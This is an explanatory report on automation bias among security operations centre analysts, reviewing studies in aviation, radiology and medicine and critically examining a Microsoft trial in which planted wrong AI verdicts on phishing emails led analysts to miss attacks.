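# Automation bias among alert analysts and how performance metrics shape their reliance on automated verdicts

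## What do alert analysts do, and what is automation bias?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Its analysts spend much of their time on alerts, which are automated notices that something may be an attack. Some alerts now come with a verdict, an automated system's judgement that the activity is malicious or benign. The analyst can check the verdict or accept it unchecked. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking for oneself, so that the person repeats the system's errors.

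Checking a verdict takes time, and many SOCs measure their work by speed and volume. It is still unclear whether these measures make analysts accept more wrong verdicts, and few researchers have studied the question inside SOCs. Most evidence on automation bias comes from other fields, mainly aviation and health care.

### From detection rule to closed ticket

An alert begins with a detection rule, a pattern that software compares with records of activity on the organisation's computers and network. A central system called the SIEM (security information and event management) collects these records. Security engineers often write broad rules because a narrow rule can miss an attack. Broad rules also produce many alerts in which the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai,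 Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls these benign triggers.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied a university SOC for 14 months, and two of them worked regular shifts there as analysts. One rule there, for example, fired when a device contacted the kind of web address that the internet company Cloudflare assigns to its "tunnels". A tunnel makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. An intruder can use one to keep access to a machine, but a student can also use one to show a friend an unfinished website.

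The alert arrives as a ticket, a record that stays open until an analyst files a report on it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how three tiers of analysts divide the work. First-line ("tier 1") analysts triage alerts, closing them as harmless or escalating them. Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for intruders that no rule has caught.

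To triage a typical alert, an analyst at the university used four kinds of system. Threat-intelligence services showed whether anyone had reported the outside address as malicious. The SIEM showed which internal address had contacted it. A third lookup matched that internal address to a device, and a fourth matched the device to its owner. Each search depended on the result of the one before, so analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and a small part of it judging alerts.

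For the last four months of the study, some experienced analysts could give the lookups to an AI assistant that the researchers had built. The assistant drafted a report in the SOC's usual format, with an assessment and a recommended action, and later added screenshots of the evidence. On 15 tunnel alerts its verdict was "uncertain", and the analysts closed all 15 as benign because they knew, as no lookup could have shown, that tunnels are ordinary on a network full of students' own devices. The assistant could not close a ticket, and an analyst had to file the report and was responsible for it.

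Three of the analysts estimated that a routine ticket takes between 8 and 20 minutes to check by hand. One estimated 20 to 30 minutes for a complex ticket, and another up to an hour for an unfamiliar one. These estimates come from a single site and were made from memory, because no system there recorded when an analyst began a manual check.

The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) point out in *REFINE* that a harmless alert nobody closes merely stays in the queue, whereas a missed threat may leave an intrusion running. A second analyst will see a wrongly escalated alert, but Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review.

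### False alarms and base rates

When a system sorts alerts, a false positive is harmless activity that it flags as malicious, and a false negative is an attack that it marks as benign. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real attacks. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks.

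In practice the base rate can be tiny. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how detection rules change over time, cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from one real SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts corresponded to true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attack attempts, and 49% were benign triggers. At ten minutes per alert, checking every alert manually would take 500 eight-hour shifts on even the quietest day, which is not feasible.

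The table shows how a low base rate affects the results of a good tool. Tsegai and colleagues built a triage system called AIDA, in which one AI agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third rules on the dispute. They tested it on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. The middle column gives the counts implied by their published error rates, and the right-hand column applies the same rates to a million alerts with Yang and colleagues' base rate.

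| | Test set, 18% attacks | Same error rates, 0.01% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 1,247 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacks flagged (true positives) | 218 | 97 |
| Attacks passed as benign (false negatives) | 7 | 3 |
| Harmless alerts flagged (false positives) | 12 | about 11,740 |
| Harmless alerts passed as benign (true negatives) | 1,010 | about 988,160 |
| Recall | 97% | 97% |
| Precision | 95% | 0.8% |

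Recall stays the same, but precision falls sharply. In the right-hand column, an analyst would see about 121 false alarms for every real attack. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked out this arithmetic for intrusion detection more than two decades ago, showing that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

About 988,000 alerts in the right-hand column have a "benign" verdict, and three of those verdicts are wrong. An analyst who accepted all of them without reading the alerts would be right more than 99.999% of the time but would miss three attacks. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here either, because a tool that marked every alert benign would score 99.99% and catch no attacks.

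The right-hand column is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from scans of a web server, and a different mix of attacks would give different error rates. Tests with an even higher share of attacks are common. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), half of one set of 100 alerts were genuine, and one of the better models caught all 50 while wrongly flagging 4 of the 50 harmless ones. At that error rate, the million alerts above would produce about 80,000 false alarms, even though the test result looks excellent.

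### Automation bias and what resembles it

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots, gave automation bias its usual definition: the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ..." (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong automated output despite evidence against it.

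Both omission and commission errors can happen in triage. An analyst makes an omission error by never opening an alert about an intrusion because a tool ranked it too low. Closing a ticket because the tool's verdict is "benign", although the login records on the screen point to a stolen password, is a commission error. So is disabling an employee's account on a wrong "malicious" verdict when the evidence shows an ordinary business trip. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from outside security, the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that involved no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

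Automation bias is one form of over-reliance, which means accepting automated outputs that are wrong. The opposite error, under-reliance, means rejecting outputs that are right. An analyst who distrusts a good tool wastes time and may dismiss a correct warning. An override, a final human decision that differs from the automated verdict, can therefore correct an error or introduce one.

Complacency is too little monitoring, as when an analyst stops opening the logs because the tool has been right for weeks. Automation bias affects the decision itself. An analyst who reads all the evidence and still defers to the verdict shows automation bias without complacency. The two often occur together, and writers do not always separate them. Kahn and colleagues, for example, treat reduced vigilance as part of automation bias. The distinction matters for a SOC because the remedies differ. A screen that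 forces analysts to open the logs might cure complacency without making them less likely to defer to the verdict.

Alert fatigue is nearly the opposite of automation bias, because a fatigued analyst has seen hundreds of false alarms and no longer takes alarms seriously. By Ndichu and colleagues' definition, fatigue sets in when at least one of three quantities exceeds what the site can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, or the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. But fatigue can lead to automation bias. Ndichu and colleagues list several ways analysts cope with too many poor alerts, including suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity and relying too much on the severity scores that tools assign.

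If a tool is almost always right and a check takes 15 minutes, analysts may be justified in accepting most of its verdicts, even though some errors will get through. Accepting a wrong verdict therefore doesn't prove automation bias by itself. The analyst must also have had evidence within reach that would have exposed the error, and have relied on the verdict instead of looking at or weighing that evidence. How much checking is reasonable depends on how often the tool errs, how much harm a missed attack would do and how long the check takes. Researchers can determine whether an analyst showed bias in an experiment, where they plant both the error and the evidence. This is much harder in a working SOC, because nobody may ever learn that a closed alert was an attack.

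### Throughput metrics

A throughput metric measures how much work people do or how fast they do it. The simplest are counts, such as tickets closed per shift or incidents handled per month. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the annual survey by the training organisation SANS, found that the number of incidents handled has been the metric SOCs report most often for ten years running. About 70% of respondents named it, and it was also the leading metric for setting SOC budgets. These answers describe whole teams, so they do not show how many managers apply such counts to individual analysts.

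Speed metrics are usually averages. Mean time to respond is the average time a team takes to respond to an alert or incident, and mean time to remediate is the average time until someone has fixed the problem. Both are abbreviated MTTR, and *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also uses MTTR for mean time to triage, so an MTTR figure is hard to interpret without its definition.

Banstola and colleagues timed each ticket from when an analyst loaded it into the assistant until closure, including handovers and any time after a shift ended. Times ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days, with a median of 11.5 minutes. The researchers reported medians because a few tickets left open overnight would dominate a mean.

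### How much triage AI does now

Automated systems were closing alerts before large language models were available. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier machine-learning system, AACT, that closed benign alerts and escalated critical ones by imitating analysts' past decisions. Newer systems use large language models, which can search logs, gather evidence and write up a verdict with reasons.

AI use is widespread but often informal. In Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined SOC workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a second SANS survey, of 536 practitioners, in which 78% used AI in their security strategy. Only 7% of those users called their deployment fully autonomous, with very little human oversight, and 27% called it mature production. Bromiley works for a security vendor.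 The question also covered AI in cybersecurity generally, so the 7% doesn't measure how many SOCs let AI close alerts alone.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most wanted AI to assist with triage, not take it over. One security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. As practitioners delegated more to AI, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks through over-reliance.

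Tests of the tools partly support that worry. Before they built AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues ran five common AI agent designs on the same alerts, and every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. AIDA missed 3.1% with the same underlying language model, so much of the difference came from the system's design. Chen and colleagues tested an agent meant to close false positives on its own, using four types of alert from a large company's SOC. On alerts from a later period, it caught every threat in three types and missed about 19% in the fourth. The test counted an alert as a threat only if the company's analysts had escalated it, so when the agent closed an attack that the analysts had also wrongly closed, that counted as a correct dismissal.

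Many teams would have trouble noticing such misses in their own tools. In Bromiley's survey, only 25% tracked recall, while 45% judged whether the AI worked by time and cost savings, the most common measure. The survey also found that 37% of respondents were confident in AI decisions on alert triage without human involvement.

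## How often do people accept wrong automated advice?

Researchers measure how often people accept wrong advice by deliberately putting errors into an automated aid's advice. Outside security, they have found rates from about 17% in one experiment with radiologists to about 65% in a flight simulation. The participants were mostly students, clinicians and military cadets. The experiments differ in how often the aid was wrong and in what counts as accepting its advice.

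### Flight simulations

Mosier and Skitka began studying automation bias in the 1990s with simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Each of 80 students completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map and another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

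Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%). Students without it, who had to watch the instruments for every event, missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). Both groups had the same instruments and events, so the extra omission errors came from having the aid. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

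These students believed the aid missed some events. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of them, when it actually announced 94%. Students who missed more events were more likely to agree that the aid had let them hand over responsibility for watching the instruments.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies, most of which failed. Adding a co-pilot reduced neither kind of error. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which crews of two professional pilots made the same kinds of error.

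### Radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

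*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. It compares each reader's ratings with and without AI. The table's two middle columns give the mammogram results, and the two right-hand columns show how often readers rated a scan "unremarkable" when the AI's finding on it was a false alarm.

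| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable, without AI | Same scans, with AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

More experienced readers were less likely to accept the wrong advice in both studies, but the groups were small. The most experienced mammography group had only five radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. Each percentage for the brain scans is based on 30 readings. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found no significant difference in errors between more and less experienced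 readers.

The mammography figures are hard to interpret because no radiologist read the images without a suggestion. The fall from about 80% to 20% combines the effect of losing a correct suggestion with the effect of receiving a misleading one. It therefore overstates the harm if some of these radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms wrongly on their own. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

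In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the tool got wrong. On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images when using the tool.

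On 14 other cases, where the tool raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly passed) rose from 21% to 39% when they used it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it when working alone, but only two did with the tool. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Practice may also have helped, since every reader used the tool in the second round, but it cannot easily explain why they missed more cancers in that round. The nearest equivalent to those missed cancers in a SOC is an attack that a triage tool passes as benign.

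### Physicians and language models

The most direct test with a large language model is a randomised trial from Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references whenever they wanted. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

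Physicians with error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model. The average effect includes physicians who never read the errors, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

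The trial shows that physicians who had taken a course in AI still accepted wrong advice. Every participant had taken the course and had access to the model, so the trial can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, gave only some physicians a language model. Among the 58 who completed it, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The two trials had different participants, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a model with errors in half its answers could still have been more useful than no model.

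Some people judge a case correctly but still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, trainee radiologists sometimes received an estimate of cancer risk that contradicted the true finding. When they still categorized the case correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3% of evaluations.

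Evidence from the care of real patients is scarcer and mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had mislabelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, which suggests that physicians were not simply copying it. However, physicians who write independent notes can still miss a chatbot's errors, and the comparison did not test for that.

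### What makes the rate higher or lower

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It says the size and persistence of the bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It also notes that researchers have little access to records of how people use AI in practice, and that few studies follow users over a long period.

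In one large experiment, 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Effort may explain some of the differences between studies, because many participants have little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. All four studies without bias used experts on tasks close to their own jobs. Where experts on realistic tasks did show bias, the evidence was much weaker. The results from radiologists and physicians show that expertise doesn't remove the problem, but rates from online workers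 are a poor guide to professional work.

People can accept an aid's advice more uncritically when the aid is more reliable, because they have less reason to keep checking it if they have not seen it fail. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

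The experimental rates are hard to apply to a SOC, partly because the advice in the experiments was wrong far more often than in the earlier illustration of a million alerts, where three of about 988,000 "benign" verdicts were wrong. The advice was wrong on 12% of events in Skitka's experiment, on 30% of the test mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' and on half the cases for one group of physicians. If frequent errors keep people alert, analysts could accept a larger share of the wrong verdicts than the participants did. On the other hand, researchers often choose errors that are plausible enough to mislead, and participants know their mistakes have no consequences. Both could make the experimental rates higher than those in real work.

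Competing tasks are another suspected cause. The students in the flight simulation also had to attend to a joystick, and most early evidence came from people doing several things at once. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites earlier research that found the bias in people with only one task, and suggests that the difficulty of checking the output may be enough to cause it. Analysts have both problems, because they handle a queue of tickets and each check can require several searches.

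Changes to the interface have had some success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. But the ratings came from three other language models, so physicians could also use them to see which answers to doubt. The gain may come more from this second opinion than from more careful thinking.

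Explanations of an AI's output can reduce or increase people's reliance on wrong advice. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, Abbate, Penco and colleagues had six radiologists review 200 mammograms. When the AI's output was deliberately wrong, the radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of cases. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its output, the figure fell to about 17%. But Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), which summarises a review of 45 studies, warns that explanations can make clinicians trust incorrect recommendations.

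*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for software vulnerabilities, cites research that may explain the difference. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A radiologist can look at a highlighted area in seconds, but checking a fluent written argument for a diagnosis may take almost as much work as making the diagnosis. The same is probably true of a long written case for closing an alert.

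### Is it reasonable to follow an aid that is usually right?

If an aid is right more often than its user, the user may get more answers right by always following it than by relying on their own judgement. In that case, it seems unfair to call the user biased for accepting the aid's errors.

Skitka's figures give this objection some support. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. Those with the aid got about 11 more right on the events it handled properly, but about 6 fewer right on the 12 it got wrong. A student who always followed the aid would have got 88 right.

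Medicine offers stronger examples. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial of almost 106,000 women, in which readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The image-reading workload was also 44% lower with AI. In another trial, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4, 74% for those who could not and 92% for the model alone, so the typical physician would have scored higher by copying its answers. Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together.

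These results show that an aid can cause automation bias and still be worth having, but not that every accepted error was sensible. Deference is easiest to defend when checking takes a lot of effort, and in the flight simulation the students only had to glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate. Even a glance takes some attention from the joystick, so they may have been saving their attention for the harder task of steering. If so, the aided students should have steered better than the unaided ones. Skitka found no significant difference in their steering, and both groups reported the same effort. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the benefit could have been too small to detect.

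People may also defer in this way to any confident adviser. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled for some as coming from an AI system and for others as coming from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the tool's verdict with a senior colleague's opinion might therefore not make analysts in a SOC more critical.

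A study can separate bias from sensible deference only if participants have evidence they can check themselves and an unaided control group judges the same cases. Without that group, nobody can tell whether the advice caused an error or failed to prevent it. Taib and colleagues' study meets both conditions. The readers had caught 71% of the same cancers on their own, which shows that the signs were visible and the readers knew how to interpret them. Qazi and colleagues' trial gave physicians the case details and outside references, but it had no unaided group to show how many would have reached the right diagnosis from them.

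A stricter method is to ask people for a judgement before giving them the advice, then count how often they abandon a correct answer after wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used this sequence in a survey experiment on identifying military targets, with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries. They found that the cadets were less prone to bias than the public and that the cadets' trust in the algorithm better matched its reliability.

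This method may understate the bias in ordinary work. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. An analyst who opens a ticket with the verdict already on screen has not decided first, and may be easier to mislead.

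## What do security analysts do when an AI tool is wrong?

When an AI tool wrongly calls an attack benign, professional security analysts miss it more often than they would without the tool. The best evidence comes from a Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Analysts who saw a wrong "benign" verdict on a malicious email missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the AI. A wrong "malicious" verdict made little measurable difference. Most other studies of security teams either had no way to determine when the AI was wrong or relied on analysts' descriptions of their own habits.

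### How the Microsoft trial worked

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Many organisations ask staff to report suspicious emails, and someone has to sort the reports. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of these reports are false alarms. It sells an AI agent that reads each reported email and gives a verdict with a short explanation. James Bono, who ran the trial, works for Microsoft.

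The study used 93 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported, of which expert graders judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified every email correctly, so Bono had to create errors to study. He took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "benign" and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one. He made ten wrong "benign" verdicts and five wrong "malicious" ones, and checked that no explanation obviously contradicted its email.

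Each of the 167 analysts judged 25 emails one at a time and could not go back. Five emails were malicious and 20 were harmless, and the agent's verdict was wrong on one of each. For every email, analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the email's source text, a list of its web addresses and pictures of the pages they led to.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and their queue began with the five emails the agent had labeled malicious. They also learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "benign" verdicts were right, which was true of their 25 emails. The 59 in the "blind" group had the same queue order as the aware group but did not know an agent had arranged it.

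Pay depended on both speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified correctly and one point for each harmless one. Bono ranked them by points and by how fast they finished, then multiplied the two percentiles to get a combined score. The top tenth received $85, the next tenth $70 and the tenth after that $55. Everyone else who made an honest effort received $35. All three groups worked under this scheme, so the trial can't show whether paying for speed made analysts accept more verdicts.

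### What the wrong verdicts did

The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's answer, so its column shows how often people reached that answer on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group gave the same answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", right | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| "Benign", right | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
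| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
| "Benign", wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

Each analyst saw only one wrong verdict of each kind, so the 46% is about 26 of 56 people and the 17% is about 9 of 52. The published percentages imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 46 points for the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it. The central estimate of 29 points is close to the 32-point fall that Taib and colleagues measured when NHS mammogram readers used a tool that had missed a cancer.

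The control group caught 83% of these malicious emails without help, so professionals could recognize them from the available evidence. The analysts who passed them after reading a "benign" verdict could have opened the same evidence with one click.

The verdicts also reduced false alarms. Unaided analysts flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent correctly called benign, while the aware group flagged 14%. But agreement with the agent rose by similar amounts whether its "benign" verdict was right or wrong, so the verdicts seem to have made analysts more willing to call emails benign rather than better at spotting attacks.

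Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They were only slightly more likely than the control group to accept a wrong one, and they spent about 53% longer on malicious emails. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the interval around the 6-point difference runs from about 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more, which doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Bono also didn't test whether wrong "benign" verdicts misled people more than wrong "malicious" ones, and in samples this small the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. A larger effect from wrong "benign" verdicts is still plausible, since a "benign" verdict lets an analyst move on to the next email.

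The order of the queue complicates the comparison. Aware analysts saw all the emails with a "benign" verdict after the flagged ones, when they may have been tired or no longer expecting to find anything, while the control group saw the same emails throughout the queue. The blind group had the same order as the aware group but no verdicts, so its results on these emails would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts. Bono does not report those results separately.

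The planted errors may also differ from real ones. Bono put them on malicious emails that the agent and most unaided analysts had recognised. Emails that the agent really misjudges may be harder for people too, in which case the control group would miss more and the gap would shrink. On the other hand, an explanation borrowed from another email is probably less convincing than one the agent writes for its own mistake.

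The analysts' reliance on the tool may have been a sensible response to the trial's pay scheme rather than bias. An analyst who copied all 25 verdicts without opening a single folder would have scored 35 of 40 points and finished first. The published rates imply an average of about 33 points for the aware group and 29 for the control group. But the scheme penalized a missed attack only four times as heavily as a false alarm. In a company where one stolen password can let an intruder into the payroll system, the ratio could be far higher, and checking would be worthwhile more often.

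### The productivity gains

The trial's headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, is an estimate, and no group worked at that rate. Bono calculated it for a setup in which the agent closes every email it calls benign and analysts see only the rest. He used the aware group's results on the flagged emails and assumed that the agent made no mistakes, just as it made none on the original 93 emails.

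That assumption is generous, because an agent that misses more than a fifth of malicious emails in the long run could still score perfectly on 11 of them. Bono describes 80% precision and 80% recall as close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. At those rates the gain falls to 5.0 times, and to 3.1 times if a fifth of the emails are malicious instead of about an eighth. Both gains are still large, and roughly four-fifths of each comes from analysts not having to read the emails that the agent calls benign. The rest comes from the verdicts and explanations.

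When analysts read all 25 emails, the agent saved little or no time. The aware group took 50.5 minutes on average and the control group 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but they only make sense as minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 each add up to 50, so the aware group's 50.5 is the total for all 25 emails, and nobody could open and judge that many in 50 seconds.

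Malicious emails found per minute is itself a throughput metric. It counts attacks that analysts confirm but not attacks that the agent closes. Bono's formula leaves out the agent's recall, so an agent that flagged only the few most obvious attacks and closed the rest could score as well as one that found nearly all of them.

Recall, the share of malicious emails caught, was 79% in the control group. When the agent closes emails it labels "benign" without an analyst seeing them, recall is 88% with a perfect agent and 70% with the 80% agent. After adjusting for analysts' experience, the 80% agent's shortfall from the control group is 4 points and not statistically significant, though a difference that isn't significant in a small sample may still be real. Bono interprets the result to mean that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. But the trial was designed to test whether recall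 would stay within about 3 points of manual work, and both the raw shortfall of 9 points and the adjusted shortfall of 4 exceed that margin.

Precision, the share of flagged emails that were malicious, improved under every assumption. It was 42% in the control group and 88% under the arrangement with the 80% agent. F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 48% higher than in unaided work when the arrangement used that agent and 77% higher when it used a perfect one.

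### Should the agent close "benign" emails unseen?

Bono recommends that the tool resolve emails it judges benign without showing them to analysts. He argues that analysts mostly agree with "benign" verdicts anyway, so reviewing these emails takes time and adds very little protection. Microsoft describes its agent as already working this way, resolving false positives and escalating only malicious cases. The company now also offers a more general Security Alert Triage Agent and expects it to handle a wider range of alerts, so the advice could become important well beyond email.

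The trial's figures allow a rough test. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, of which 11.88% are malicious, as in Bono's sample from live operations, and the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall. It flags 119 emails, 95 of them malicious, and calls the other 881 benign. About 24 of those 881 are malicious. The table compares three ways of handling them.

| What happens to the 881 "benign" emails | Malicious emails found | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails flagged | Analysts' time |
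|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them unseen | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 hours |
| Analysts review them and see the verdicts | 13 | 11 | about 120 | 26 hours |
| Analysts review them without any verdicts | 20 | 4 | about 300 | 35 hours |

The second row uses the aware group's error rates and 1.8 minutes per email, and the third uses the control group's rates and 2.4 minutes. Both rows are based on the optimistic assumption that analysts would be as careful over 881 emails as over 25. They also leave out the time spent clearing needless alarms. If a senior analyst spent ten minutes on each, 120 alarms would add 20 hours.

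On these assumptions, the claim that review adds little protection is too strong, because analysts who see the verdicts would still catch more than half of the agent's misses. The claim about effort is better supported, since each malicious email found this way takes about two hours of reading and comes with nine false alarms. By comparison, reading the 119 flagged emails would take under six hours and yield about 84 malicious ones.

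Whether two hours is too much depends on how much harm a missed phishing email does. Someone had already reported each of these emails as suspicious, so that person may not have fallen for it, but colleagues who received the same message may have been less careful. Microsoft's software uses the agent's output to look for similar threats, so a wrong "benign" verdict might also leave the other copies in place, though Bono's trial did not examine this.

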